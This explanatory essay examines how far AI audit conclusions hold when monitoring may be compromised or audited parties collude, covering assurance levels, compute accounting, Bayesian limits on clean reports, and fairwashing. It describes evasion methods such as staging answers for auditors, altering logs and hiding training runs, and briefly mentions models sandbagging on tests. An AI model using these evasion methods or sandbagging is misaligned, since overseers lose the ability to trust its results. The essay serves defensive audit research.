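# How far AI audit conclusions hold when monitoring may be compromised or audited parties may collude

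## What does an AI audit conclude, and what does it take for granted?

In an audit, such as one of a company's accounts, a qualified party systematically gathers evidence and compares what an organisation does with what it claims, or with a set standard. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, sort AI audits by who conducts them. In an internal audit, a company's own team checks its data, models and procedures. External audits are done by outsiders: audit firms, researchers, civil society groups, government bodies or, under the European Union's AI Act, "notified bodies", which are independent organisations that member states appoint to assess certain high-risk systems. Outsiders seldom see the results of internal audits and tend not to trust them, so external audits attract most of the interest. The party being audited, usually an AI company, is called the auditee.

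*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of external audit for the companies that build the most capable models. Such an audit combines verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power that went into a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The auditor has deep access to information that the company does not publish.

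A model test is much narrower. Someone sends tasks to one version of one model and scores the output. The score can be perfectly correct and still be a poor guide to the company, and Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as one an abstraction error. They describe four ways to fall into it:

- The tested model is the best-behaved of many, and nobody looks at an internal tool with wider permissions.
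- Someone loosens a filter or connects a new tool after the test, so that the system in use is no longer the system on which the tester reported.
- Each component is safe alone, and the assembled system is not.
- The company guards its public interface well but leaves the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) poorly protected behind it.

An audit has to cover the models and the software around them, as well as the computing hardware and how the company allocates it. It also has to cover governance, meaning who decides what, who writes the documents, and what incentives they have. The audit needs to include hardware because a large unannounced training run could add more to a company's risk than the product it sells.

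### From the event to the reader

An auditor might have to confirm that a company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed threshold of computation over the past six months. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, and a large one occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The auditor can confirm a disclosed run by examining it, but can confirm that there were no others only by accounting for everything the company's chips did.

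When chips do work in a data centre, software on the cluster records which job ran, on how many chips, for how long and under whose account. The monitoring consists of that software and the logs, sensors and test interfaces through which the auditor learns what the auditee did. An auditor who relies on it assumes that it covers every chip that matters, but a run on rented machines that the auditor has never heard of leaves nothing in the records the auditor reads. The auditor also assumes that the software accurately records what happened. If an engineer labels a training job as customer traffic, the record will be false.

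The record is then stored, perhaps for months, on machines that the company administers. The auditor assumes that nobody deletes, edits or adds entries during that time, and that the company hands over all of it. Brundage and colleagues treat completeness as one of the main unsolved problems, because some of the most consequential acts leave very little evidence. Their example is a person who walks out of a data centre with model weights on a USB stick.

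The next step is the analysis, which for this claim uses compute accounting. This means tracking the use of computing power systematically enough to check that it went where the company says. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and the auditor looks at a period of 1,000 hours, about six weeks. The auditor then has 10 million chip-hours to account for. The records assign 6 million to disclosed training runs, 3 million to serving customers and 0.6 million to idle time and repairs, which leaves 0.4 million unexplained. If the threshold is 1 million chip-hours, the unexplained time is too short for a hidden run of that size.

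The subtraction is reliable only if its inputs are true. The auditor would get the same result if 1.5 million of the "customer" chip-hours were really training, or if the company owned another 2,000 chips that appear in no inventory. The subtraction also misses a training run that takes 0.4 million chip-hours from each of three successive periods, unless the auditor adds the periods together. The audit also assumes that the auditor is competent enough to notice such problems and honest enough to pursue them.

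The auditor then writes a report, which Brundage and colleagues want to include the scope, the exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. The company may correct factual errors in the draft. Its board receives the full text, and the public may get only a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair. The assumption is that the auditor reports what they found and that the summary keeps any reservations. A clean report is one in which the auditor states that they found no violation.

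Finally, a regulator, customer, insurer or other reader has to read the conclusion together with its period, threshold and exclusions, and assume that nothing important has changed since. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption stops holding. That also depends on monitoring, because somebody has to notice the change.

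### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much of this chain the auditor checks and how much they accept without checking. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with a stated degree of confidence in the audit's conclusion and a description of the errors the audit can and cannot rule out. In the table, black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

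| Level | Access | Methods | Example conclusion | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Black-box access to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paper and practice; undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment |
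| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of compute allocation; safety documents; staff across several functions | Repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations; checking that the audited model is the deployed one; deeper red-teaming | The auditor reproduced the internal evaluations, and the company followed its release procedure | Anything outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
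| AAL-3, high (several years) | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic proof of origin; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring of models, deployments and compute; review of major decisions as they happen | No undisclosed training runs above the threshold | Compromised monitoring; multiparty collusion; compromised hardware supply chains |
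| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs throughout; weights, data and configurations; facilities at short notice | Hardware attestation; unannounced inspections; several separate audit teams; attacks on the verification tools themselves | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

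At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence, but assumes that the sampled areas are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The auditor cannot rule out undisclosed training runs at either level, and so can make the claim from the six-month example only at AAL-3, where it is the illustrative conclusion: "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold."

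Auditors at AAL-3 assume that "monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent". They cannot detect extremely sophisticated deception that involves "compromised monitoring infrastructure or multiparty collusion", nor can they detect "compromised hardware supply chains". Monitoring is compromised when it no longer shows what happened, either because someone altered, left out or invented records or because the tool was faulty. Collusion is coordination between parties whose separate accounts the auditor treats as independent checks on each other. A hardware supply chain is compromised when someone tampers with the hardware before it reaches the data centre.

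These exclusions are broader than the words "extremely sophisticated" suggest. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 audit to catch most concealment. But a company that wanted to hide a large run would naturally start with the job records, which are part of the monitoring. How much sophistication this takes, and therefore how much assurance a clean AAL-3 report gives, depends on who administers the logs and how well the cryptographic proof of origin works. Brundage and colleagues accept a version of this, writing that a reader who believes the company would use any opportunity to deceive would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are very high.

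At AAL-4, auditors test what AAL-3 assumes. Logs are tamper-evident, so an outsider can detect any later change to them, though not prevent one. Chips provide attestation, which is a signed statement, produced in hardware, of which code and configuration they are running. Auditors take sample hardware apart to look for tampering. Several teams, selected independently and with no shared dependencies, examine the company separately, and whistleblowers can earn a bounty for disclosing computing power that the accounts leave out. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the verification of arms-control treaties. They write in their summary that auditors at this level can rule out materially significant deception, but they grant in the detailed description that no verification regime gives absolute guarantees. The more guarded statement is safer to rely on. AAL-4 is also only a design so far, since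 they judge it infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult.

### The same limit in financial auditing

Auditors of company accounts work under a similar limit. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the Irish regulator's edition of an international standard, auditors aim for "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because most of the evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

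IAASA defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. It depends on how likely the accounts are to be wrong before the audit begins, and on detection risk, the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that exists. The audit is also based on the premise that managers have acknowledged their responsibility to give the auditor all relevant information they know of and unrestricted access to staff, but acknowledging this responsibility does not guarantee that they will meet it.

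The current standard on fraud from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Fraud is harder to find than error because people who commit it also hide it, and procedures that work well against error may fail against fraud. Fraud by managers is harder to find than fraud by other employees because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls. Collusion makes fraud harder still to find because it may lead the auditor to regard evidence as "persuasive when it is, in fact, false". A properly planned and performed audit may therefore miss some material fraud. IAASB still does not allow auditors to settle for weaker evidence, and they must investigate when they have reason to doubt that a document is authentic.

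The limit is probably tighter for AI companies. Accountants can let small misstatements pass as immaterial, but Brundage and colleagues point out that a small change in an AI company, such as switching off one safety feature, can have large consequences. Accountants can also write to a client's bank, which is an independent source, meaning that it supplies evidence about the auditee's behaviour that the auditee does not control. For a training run, the nearest equivalents might be an electricity supplier's meter readings or a chip seller's delivery records, and neither shows what the chips were computing.

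### Four kinds of failure

The assumptions can fail in four ways that call for different remedies.

With staged answers, the auditee behaves one way for the auditor and another way for everyone else. The company might put a more cautious model behind the test interface, or coach staff before interviews. The model itself may underperform on purpose in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The logs of such a test can be complete and accurate without showing how the auditee behaves outside the audit.

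Altered or missing records are a failure of monitoring. IAASB lists examples from accounting: forged documents, omitted transactions, invented entries, and weak controls over computer event logs, where people share a generic login or change an identity to conceal what they did. Records can also be missing because a logger broke, without anyone being dishonest. Tamper-evident logs help detect later edits, but they don't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

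Auditors can fail together because they share a blind spot or an interest. If three teams use the same test suite and read the same data feed, one flaw in the feed misleads all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A shared interest may simply be the hope of being hired again. One defence is a back-check, a second inspection of audited work to test the auditor. Brundage and colleagues provide for something close to this at AAL-3, where an oversight body can inspect the audit itself.

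The remaining failure is coordination among the audited parties. An auditor who doubts a company's compute figures may ask its cloud provider, but if the two have agreed on a number beforehand, their matching answers are no evidence that the number is correct. The same problem arises when two AI companies report on each other or when one AI system monitors another. Even without collusion, a cloud provider acting in good faith adds no evidence if it copies its figures from the company's own dashboard, because the two will always match.

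## How much does a clean report show if the monitoring may have failed?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In an audit it gives the chance that a company has broken a rule even though the auditor found nothing. The calculation needs three numbers:

- v is the chance of a violation before the audit begins.
- d is the chance that working monitoring catches a violation that exists.
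- c is the chance that the monitoring is compromised, given that there is a violation.

Suppose there are no false alarms, so that an innocent company always gets a clean report, and suppose that compromised monitoring never shows the violation. A guilty company can then get a clean report in two ways. Either the monitoring is compromised, which has probability c, or it works and misses the violation anyway, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − d). If m stands for the total chance of a miss, then

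m = c + (1 − c)(1 − d)

and Bayes' rule gives

chance of a violation after a clean report = vm / (vm + 1 − v).

Suppose innocent companies always get clean reports and guilty ones get them with probability m. A clean report then favours innocence by a ratio of 1/m. Because m is at least c, the probability that the monitoring has failed, this ratio is at most 1/c. If c is 5%, a clean report favours innocence by at most 20 to 1, however good the monitor is when it works. False alarms would only lower the ratio, since innocent companies would get fewer clean reports.

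The table works this out for v = 10% and d = 99%.

| c | Chance that a violator gets a clean report (m) | Strength of a clean report (1/m) | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100 to 1 | 0.11% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 17 to 1 | 0.66% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 4.8 to 1 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2 to 1 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | 10% |

At c = 5%, a perfect monitor (d = 100%) would lower the last figure only from 0.66% to 0.55%, while halving c instead would lower it to 0.38%. An auditor who already catches 99% of violations when the monitoring works therefore has more to gain from protecting the monitor than from improving it. Repeating the audit doesn't help much either if the same compromise affects every repeat. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit in a model of police line-ups, where a 1% chance of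 a biased line-up kept certainty of guilt below 95% however many witnesses agreed.

The chance of compromise, c, hardly matters in a weak audit. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to spot checks of AI-generated documents. In its example, a document contains 40 claims, two of them false, and a checker who samples five at random misses both errors about 76% of the time. With the same 10% prior, a pass would leave a 7.8% chance that the document is faulty, and a 5% chance of compromise would raise this to only 7.9%. The bound matters for audits like AAL-3, where detection is supposed to be good and readers expect a lot from a clean result.

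### Why c has to be conditional on a violation

The overall rate of monitoring failure is easier to estimate than c, but using it in place of c can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 audited companies commit a violation, and 50 of those violators tamper with the monitoring while nobody else does. Monitoring has failed at 5% of all companies, but c is 50% because half of the violators tampered. A reader who used 5% would put the chance of a violation after a clean report at 0.66% instead of 5.3%.

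Companies with something to hide have the most reason to interfere, and those that expect to get away with it also have less reason to fear the audit. They can also choose how to interfere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assumes that a rational violator takes the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification regime is about as good as its weakest part. This simplification ignores violators who spread small violations over several routes, and some routes may cost too much to use. Still, an auditor estimating c should start from the easiest way around the monitoring rather than an average of all of them.

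Air pollution data provide some evidence that monitoring can fail more often when there is something to record. US states measure their own air quality to show that they meet federal limits, and each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors went offline when local governments had issued pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City returned data on 88% of scheduled days on average, but its rate fell by 28 percentage points on alert days. It therefore missed about 12% of scheduled days overall and about 40% of those on which pollution was probably high.

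The Jersey City estimate rests on only 21 alerts, but Mu and colleagues ran the same test on 1,359 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Counties that already failed the federal limits were 64% more likely to have such a monitor than other counties in the same state. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency suggested an innocent reason, that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. That may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't change c, which counts every failure that coincides with a violation, whatever the motive.

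### Adverse findings are sturdier, with exceptions

If there are no false alarms, a single adverse finding proves a violation at any value of c. A company that tampers with its monitoring makes such findings rarer but no less believable.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, builds this asymmetry into rules for auditing AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails. One authenticated violation contradicts the claim that every action followed a policy, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. If the auditor has neither an authenticated violation nor this evidence, the claim is undecidable.

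Zhao imagines a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The mail gateway recorded one such email going out, but the approval server has no approval for it. This contradicts the firm's claim of compliance, even though the approval records for another email are lost. But the violation is a missing approval, so the auditor must also know that the approval log is complete. A compliant firm would look guilty if somebody had deleted the approval.

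The calculation can also include false alarms. Let f be the chance that an innocent company gets an adverse finding, and keep v at 10% and d at 99%. With f at 1%, the chance that an adverse finding is correct falls from 92% to 85% as c rises from zero to 50%. With c held at 50%, it falls from 98% to 52% as f rises from 0.1% to 5%. Readers should therefore worry mostly about f when they judge an adverse finding, though c is the main concern for a clean report.

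Planted evidence raises f. Investigators from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) found that somebody had inserted forged messages into the database of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory to implicate three people, and had deleted provisional positive tests, Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reported. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), WADA got one copy of the database from a whistleblower in October 2017 and took its own copies at the laboratory in January 2019. The messages implicating Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, entered the records more than two years after he had fled Russia, according to the NZ Herald. RUSADA (2021), the Russian anti-doping agency, calls the court's findings of manipulation one-sided and insufficiently proven.

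The deletions were harmful mainly because they made violations impossible to prove. Inside the Games reported that the tampering had damaged the cases against nearly half of the 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples. WADA said that 47 cases it had already sent to sports federations were unaffected.

An auditor who finds a record that counts against a company should ask who could have written it and whether they would gain from making it up. A log in which a company's own staff recorded an undisclosed training run is strong evidence that the run happened, because the company had no reason to invent it. If the staff also wrote that an employee who has since left was responsible, the log is much weaker evidence of that.

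### The chance that the argument is wrong

The bound on a clean report is a case of a more general argument by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the probability if the report's reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability a reader needs is

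P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

These error rates are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider, which used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of error. The collider had been running for five years before other researchers found and fixed a flaw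 in the safety argument.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. This is their answer to the objection that a flawed argument might just as well overstate the risk. They also argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt but never removes it, in reply to the complaint that any argument may be flawed.

In an AAL-3 audit, A is the assumption that monitoring works. Brundage and colleagues call the conclusion of such an audit highly likely to be true, but a reader still has to add the term for the case in which that assumption is false. With c = 5% in the worked example, violations hidden by compromised monitoring account for 0.55 of the remaining 0.66 percentage points. The problem is also worse in an audit than in physics, because a company's violation gives it a reason to corrupt the audit, while a collider's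 danger doesn't cause mistakes in the safety report. Ord and colleagues explicitly set deliberate fraud aside.

### The audit risk model

Accountants have their own formula for combining such risks. In PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), the US audit regulator's standard on audit risk, the risk that the accounts are wrong has two parts. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk comes on top. The PCAOB only calls audit risk a "function" of these, but the usual version of the model multiplies them:

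audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

If inherent risk, control risk and detection risk are each 10%, audit risk is their product, 0.1%. Multiplying them is correct as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so that control risk is the chance that controls fail when there is a misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses a misstatement that got past the controls. If the auditor rates each factor separately, multiplying them assumes they are independent. Suppose managers who falsify the accounts override the controls half the time, and then deceive the auditor half the time. Audit risk is then 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

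Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler give a milder example in Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000). Two firms have identical controls, but one is inherently riskier. Those controls are more likely to miss a misstatement at the riskier firm, so its control risk should be higher too. Auditors seem to allow for this at least partly. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to rate eight cases, and their ratings of inherent risk and control risk rose together. The study doesn't show whether the adjustment was large enough for a dishonest client.

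For documents, auditors start by assuming that c is near zero. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 240 (Revised May 2021)* (2021), the British standard on fraud, allows them to accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. This is reasonable if most clients are honest and forgeries leave signs, but a successful forgery gives the auditor no reason to doubt it.

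### Can anyone measure c?

Nobody knows c, because successful tampering goes unrecorded and no AI company has a long enough audit history to provide a base rate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which studies structured arguments that a system is safe. For a fragment of a safety case with seven components, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming that the components were independent and all had to hold. They doubt that anyone could justify such numbers, but found that trying to produce them improves the safety case.

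I think the objection rules out a precise figure for c but leaves room for useful limits.

A reader can work backwards from an acceptable risk to the largest value of c that would allow it. In the worked example, the chance of a violation after a clean report stays below 1% only if c is below about 8%. The reader then has to judge whether fewer than one violator in twelve could compromise the monitoring unnoticed, which is easier than estimating c exactly. A rough range for c is also enough for some decisions. If c is between 5% and 50%, the remaining chance of a violation is between 0.66% and 5.3%. An insurer might accept either figure, while a government that needs the chance to be below 1% would have to ask for better monitoring.

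Auditors can also plant test violations. Suppose an auditor arranges 60 unauthorised training jobs under misleading labels, without warning the people who run the monitoring, and the monitoring catches all 60. If it really missed 5% of such jobs, it would catch all 60 less than 5% of the time, so the miss rate is probably lower. This is mainly evidence about d and accidental faults, and it is little evidence about what managers would do to the logs if they had a real violation to hide.

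To learn about c, testers have to attack the monitoring itself, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-4. Accidental faults aside, c can't exceed the success rate of violators who try to compromise the monitoring, since some violators may not try. If testers with an insider's skill and access alter the logs unnoticed in 3 of 20 attempts, 15% is a rough upper estimate for c, which puts the chance of a violation after a clean report at about 1.7%. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out a success rate twice as high, and real insiders may know tricks that the testers don't.

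Independent data provide another way to check a monitor's reports. Mu and colleagues used pollution models and readings from nearby monitors to estimate fine-particle levels on the days missing from the suspicious monitors' records. On 23% of those days, the estimated level was above the federal limit for the annual average. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) compares official readings in China with satellite data. After monitoring firms won contracts from the local governments they monitored, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, but the satellite measurements did not change.

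When records are missing, an auditor can assume the worst. A podcast guest told Resources that under the US Acid Rain Program, if a power plant's data is less complete than required, the regulator fills the gaps with the highest reading from the recent past. Plants then have little to gain from switching a monitor off, and the guest described their data as very complete. An auditor of computing power could count every chip-hour without a record as part of an undisclosed training run. This would limit the damage from missing records, but not from false ones.

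## Can an audit catch a company that answers the auditor differently from its users?

Anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword in Meta's public database, the Ad Library. Regulators in Japan used it to check how many scam ads, such as fake celebrity endorsements, Meta was letting through. According to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which draws on internal company documents, Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find these ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and none in the last four days of the effort.

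Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. A prominent legislator praised the drop in scam ads. Japan did not impose the rule, though Reuters doesn't show that the clean-up was the reason. Meta staff later compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

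Stone has a point about the deleted ads, which could no longer harm anyone. But the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of the whole platform. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords bring up 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the search results to zero but the total by only 5%. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on keywords that Meta can copy, but that figure also comes from Meta.

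Meta at least showed regulators and users the same ads. A company can go further and give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives its users, which researchers call fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for explanations that make a discriminatory model look fair. Researchers now also use it for a model that behaves fairly only during an audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) cites differences that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such differences don't prove intent, since a software fault or an ordinary update could also cause them.

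### Why one source is not enough

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues expect companies to meet their duties under European law partly through audit interfaces, dedicated channels for an auditor to send questions to a model. The company runs the channel, so it knows which questions come from the auditor.

Their example is a test for discrimination. The auditor divides the approval rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the other group, and the company passes if the ratio is at least 80%, a threshold from US employment guidelines. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Its ratio is 60%, so it fails. If it changes ten of the women's refusals to approvals on the audit interface, the ratio rises to 80% and it passes, but its real customers get the same decisions as before.

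Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only this interface can't detect any manipulation that meets the threshold. The company knows the questions, the measure and the threshold. It submits its real answers if they pass, and otherwise looks for a set of answers that would. Such a set must exist for the audit to be useful, because without one every company would fail. The company can also make the substitute answers consistent enough to look like the output of a fair model, so the auditor measures them correctly but learns nothing about the real answers.

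Asking more questions only makes the auditor's estimate of the staged answers more precise. In the earlier calculation, c is 100% for a violator that stages its answers, and a clean report is no evidence that a company hasn't staged them.

In 2022 Yan and Zhang studied audits in which the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and chooses each question based on the earlier answers. In 2024 Godinot and colleagues found that some models are harder to audit than others when companies manipulate their answers, and that choosing questions cleverly can't make up for this. High-capacity models are especially hard to audit because they can fit almost any set of answers, which leaves the auditor no pattern to check the answers against.

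### Comparing the auditor's answers with the users' answers

An auditor can get around the impossibility result with a second source that shows what the company does when it isn't dealing with an auditor. For an online service, this can be the ordinary website or app. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' Two-Source Audit Model, the auditor sends questions through the audit interface, collects some results as an ordinary user, and counts the mismatches. The auditor judges separately whether the company is unfair and whether it is manipulating the audit.

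If both sources hold the same data in the same form, as with social network posts, the paper treats a single mismatch as a sign of intentional manipulation. That seems too strict, because software faults also cause mismatches.

The two sources usually differ in form. The audit interface of a hiring tool may have a field for gender, while the public application form takes only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. The researchers' rule classes names ending in a, e or i as female, treats those ending in h or y as undecided, and classes the rest as male. It is 94.2% accurate on French names. Wrong guesses will cause some mismatches even at an honest company, so the auditor needs to know how many to expect. In 127 cross-checks, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches. It would produce more than 12 less than 4% of the time, so a count above 12 is evidence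 of manipulation.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. They trained a simple model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it made positive predictions for women at 24% of the rate for men. The simulated company then changed 32% of the women's negative answers to positive ones on the audit interface, which was enough to pass. The researchers report that the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time when 127 of its 750 questions were cross-checks, and 100% of the time with about 340. However, each question used for cross-checking leaves one fewer for measuring fairness.

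A 70% detection rate is useful but leaves considerable doubt. Suppose one company in ten stages its answers like this, and the test wrongly flags 5% of honest companies. A company that passes then has a 3.4% chance of having staged its answers, and one that fails has a 39% chance of being honest. An auditor should therefore follow up a failed test with more cross-checks before accusing anyone.

The simulated company also had a ratio of only 24%, so it had to change many answers to fool the auditor. A company with a ratio of 78% would need to change far fewer, and the extra mismatches could easily be indistinguishable from the name rule's mistakes. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' conclusion that an auditor with two sources can detect any manipulation large enough to fool an auditor with one may therefore not hold for such a company.

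The auditor must not rely on the company's figure for the accuracy of that rule. If the company claims the rule is right only 80% of the time, the auditor will expect about 25 mismatches in 127, so 20 will not look suspicious, even though it would be strong evidence against the company at the rule's true accuracy. The researchers prove that a company with influence over this figure can always set it low enough to escape detection. They want auditors to take it from censuses, surveys or journalists' investigations instead.

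The method also fails if the company recognises the auditor among its users. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users. The method would not have exposed the Ad Library clean-up either, because Meta removed the ads for everyone and the two sources would have matched.

### Knowing the right answers

An auditor who can't see the answers users get may still know the right answers to some audit questions. For example, a regulator checking a content filter could collect posts that any sound filter should let through. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who collects such examples and flags a company whose answers contain more errors than a good model should make.

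The examples have to stay secret. If the company knows them, it can choose answers that are both fair enough and accurate enough, provided such answers exist. Public data sets therefore can't serve as a safeguard, although an auditor would probably try them first.

A company that doesn't know the auditor's examples does best to change only as many of its real answers as it needs to pass. Engineers solve the same problem when they repair an unfair model, so the researchers tested four published repair methods as ways to cheat. They used models that predict employment from US census data for Minnesota and models that recognise features in photographs of celebrities. The company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between the two groups, which in most cases was the entire gap.

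The researchers then varied the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, and based the error limit for each task on the accuracy of the best model they could train. The gap a company could hide without exceeding this limit shrank to zero in only one of the four cases they show, recognising a smile. That task is easy, so few unaltered answers are wrong and the auditor can set a strict limit. On harder tasks even a good model is often wrong, so altered answers look like ordinary errors.

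The method can't detect manipulation if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because making answers fairer then doesn't make them look less accurate. It also can't distinguish a dishonest company from one with a poor model, because the examples show the correct answers, which may differ from what the company tells its users.

### Hiding the questions

In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) use the Ad Library as their example of what a company can do when it sees the auditor's questions. Their method hides the questions that matter among many others.

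The fairness measure is the difference between two groups' approval rates. In an audit with 200 questions about men and 200 about women, each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point. A company whose gap is one percentage point over the limit therefore needs to change only two answers to meet it.

To catch this, the auditor can plant check questions whose answers they already have from an independent source, such as paid labellers or the company's own public service. If the company alters the answer to a check question, the auditor notices. With n audit questions, m changed answers and k check questions,

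chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the chance that a check question looks to the company like any other. With 400 questions and 20 perfectly disguised checks (q = 1), the auditor catches two changes about 9.5% of the time and forty changes about 88% of the time. Even 50 checks would catch two changes only 22% of the time. Good check questions are expensive, so the auditor would rather make the company change more answers.

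The audit runs in four steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the company answers all of them.
2. The company sends the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks the real audit questions at random from the candidates and fetches only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval that keeps the choice secret.
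4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the check questions with their known answers.

In private information retrieval, the auditor sends an encrypted list that has a one at the position of the answer it wants and zeros everywhere else. The company's server multiplies the still-encrypted list by its table of answers and sends back a result that only the auditor can read. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which helps protect the company's trade secrets.

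The company can't tell which answers to change, so it has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample can easily be higher than the gap in the full set. With 400 questions and approval rates near 50%, chance alone typically moves the sample gap by four or five points.

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three data sets and worked out how often an auditor would catch a company that wanted to hide half of its gap. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit, and q was 0.8. The detection rates below are for 50 check questions and come from the formulas, not from trials.

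| Data, and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden questions | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

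Hiding the questions roughly doubles the detection rate, except where it is already high. In the last row, hiding them helped little. The gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the questions, so the company had to change very few answers.

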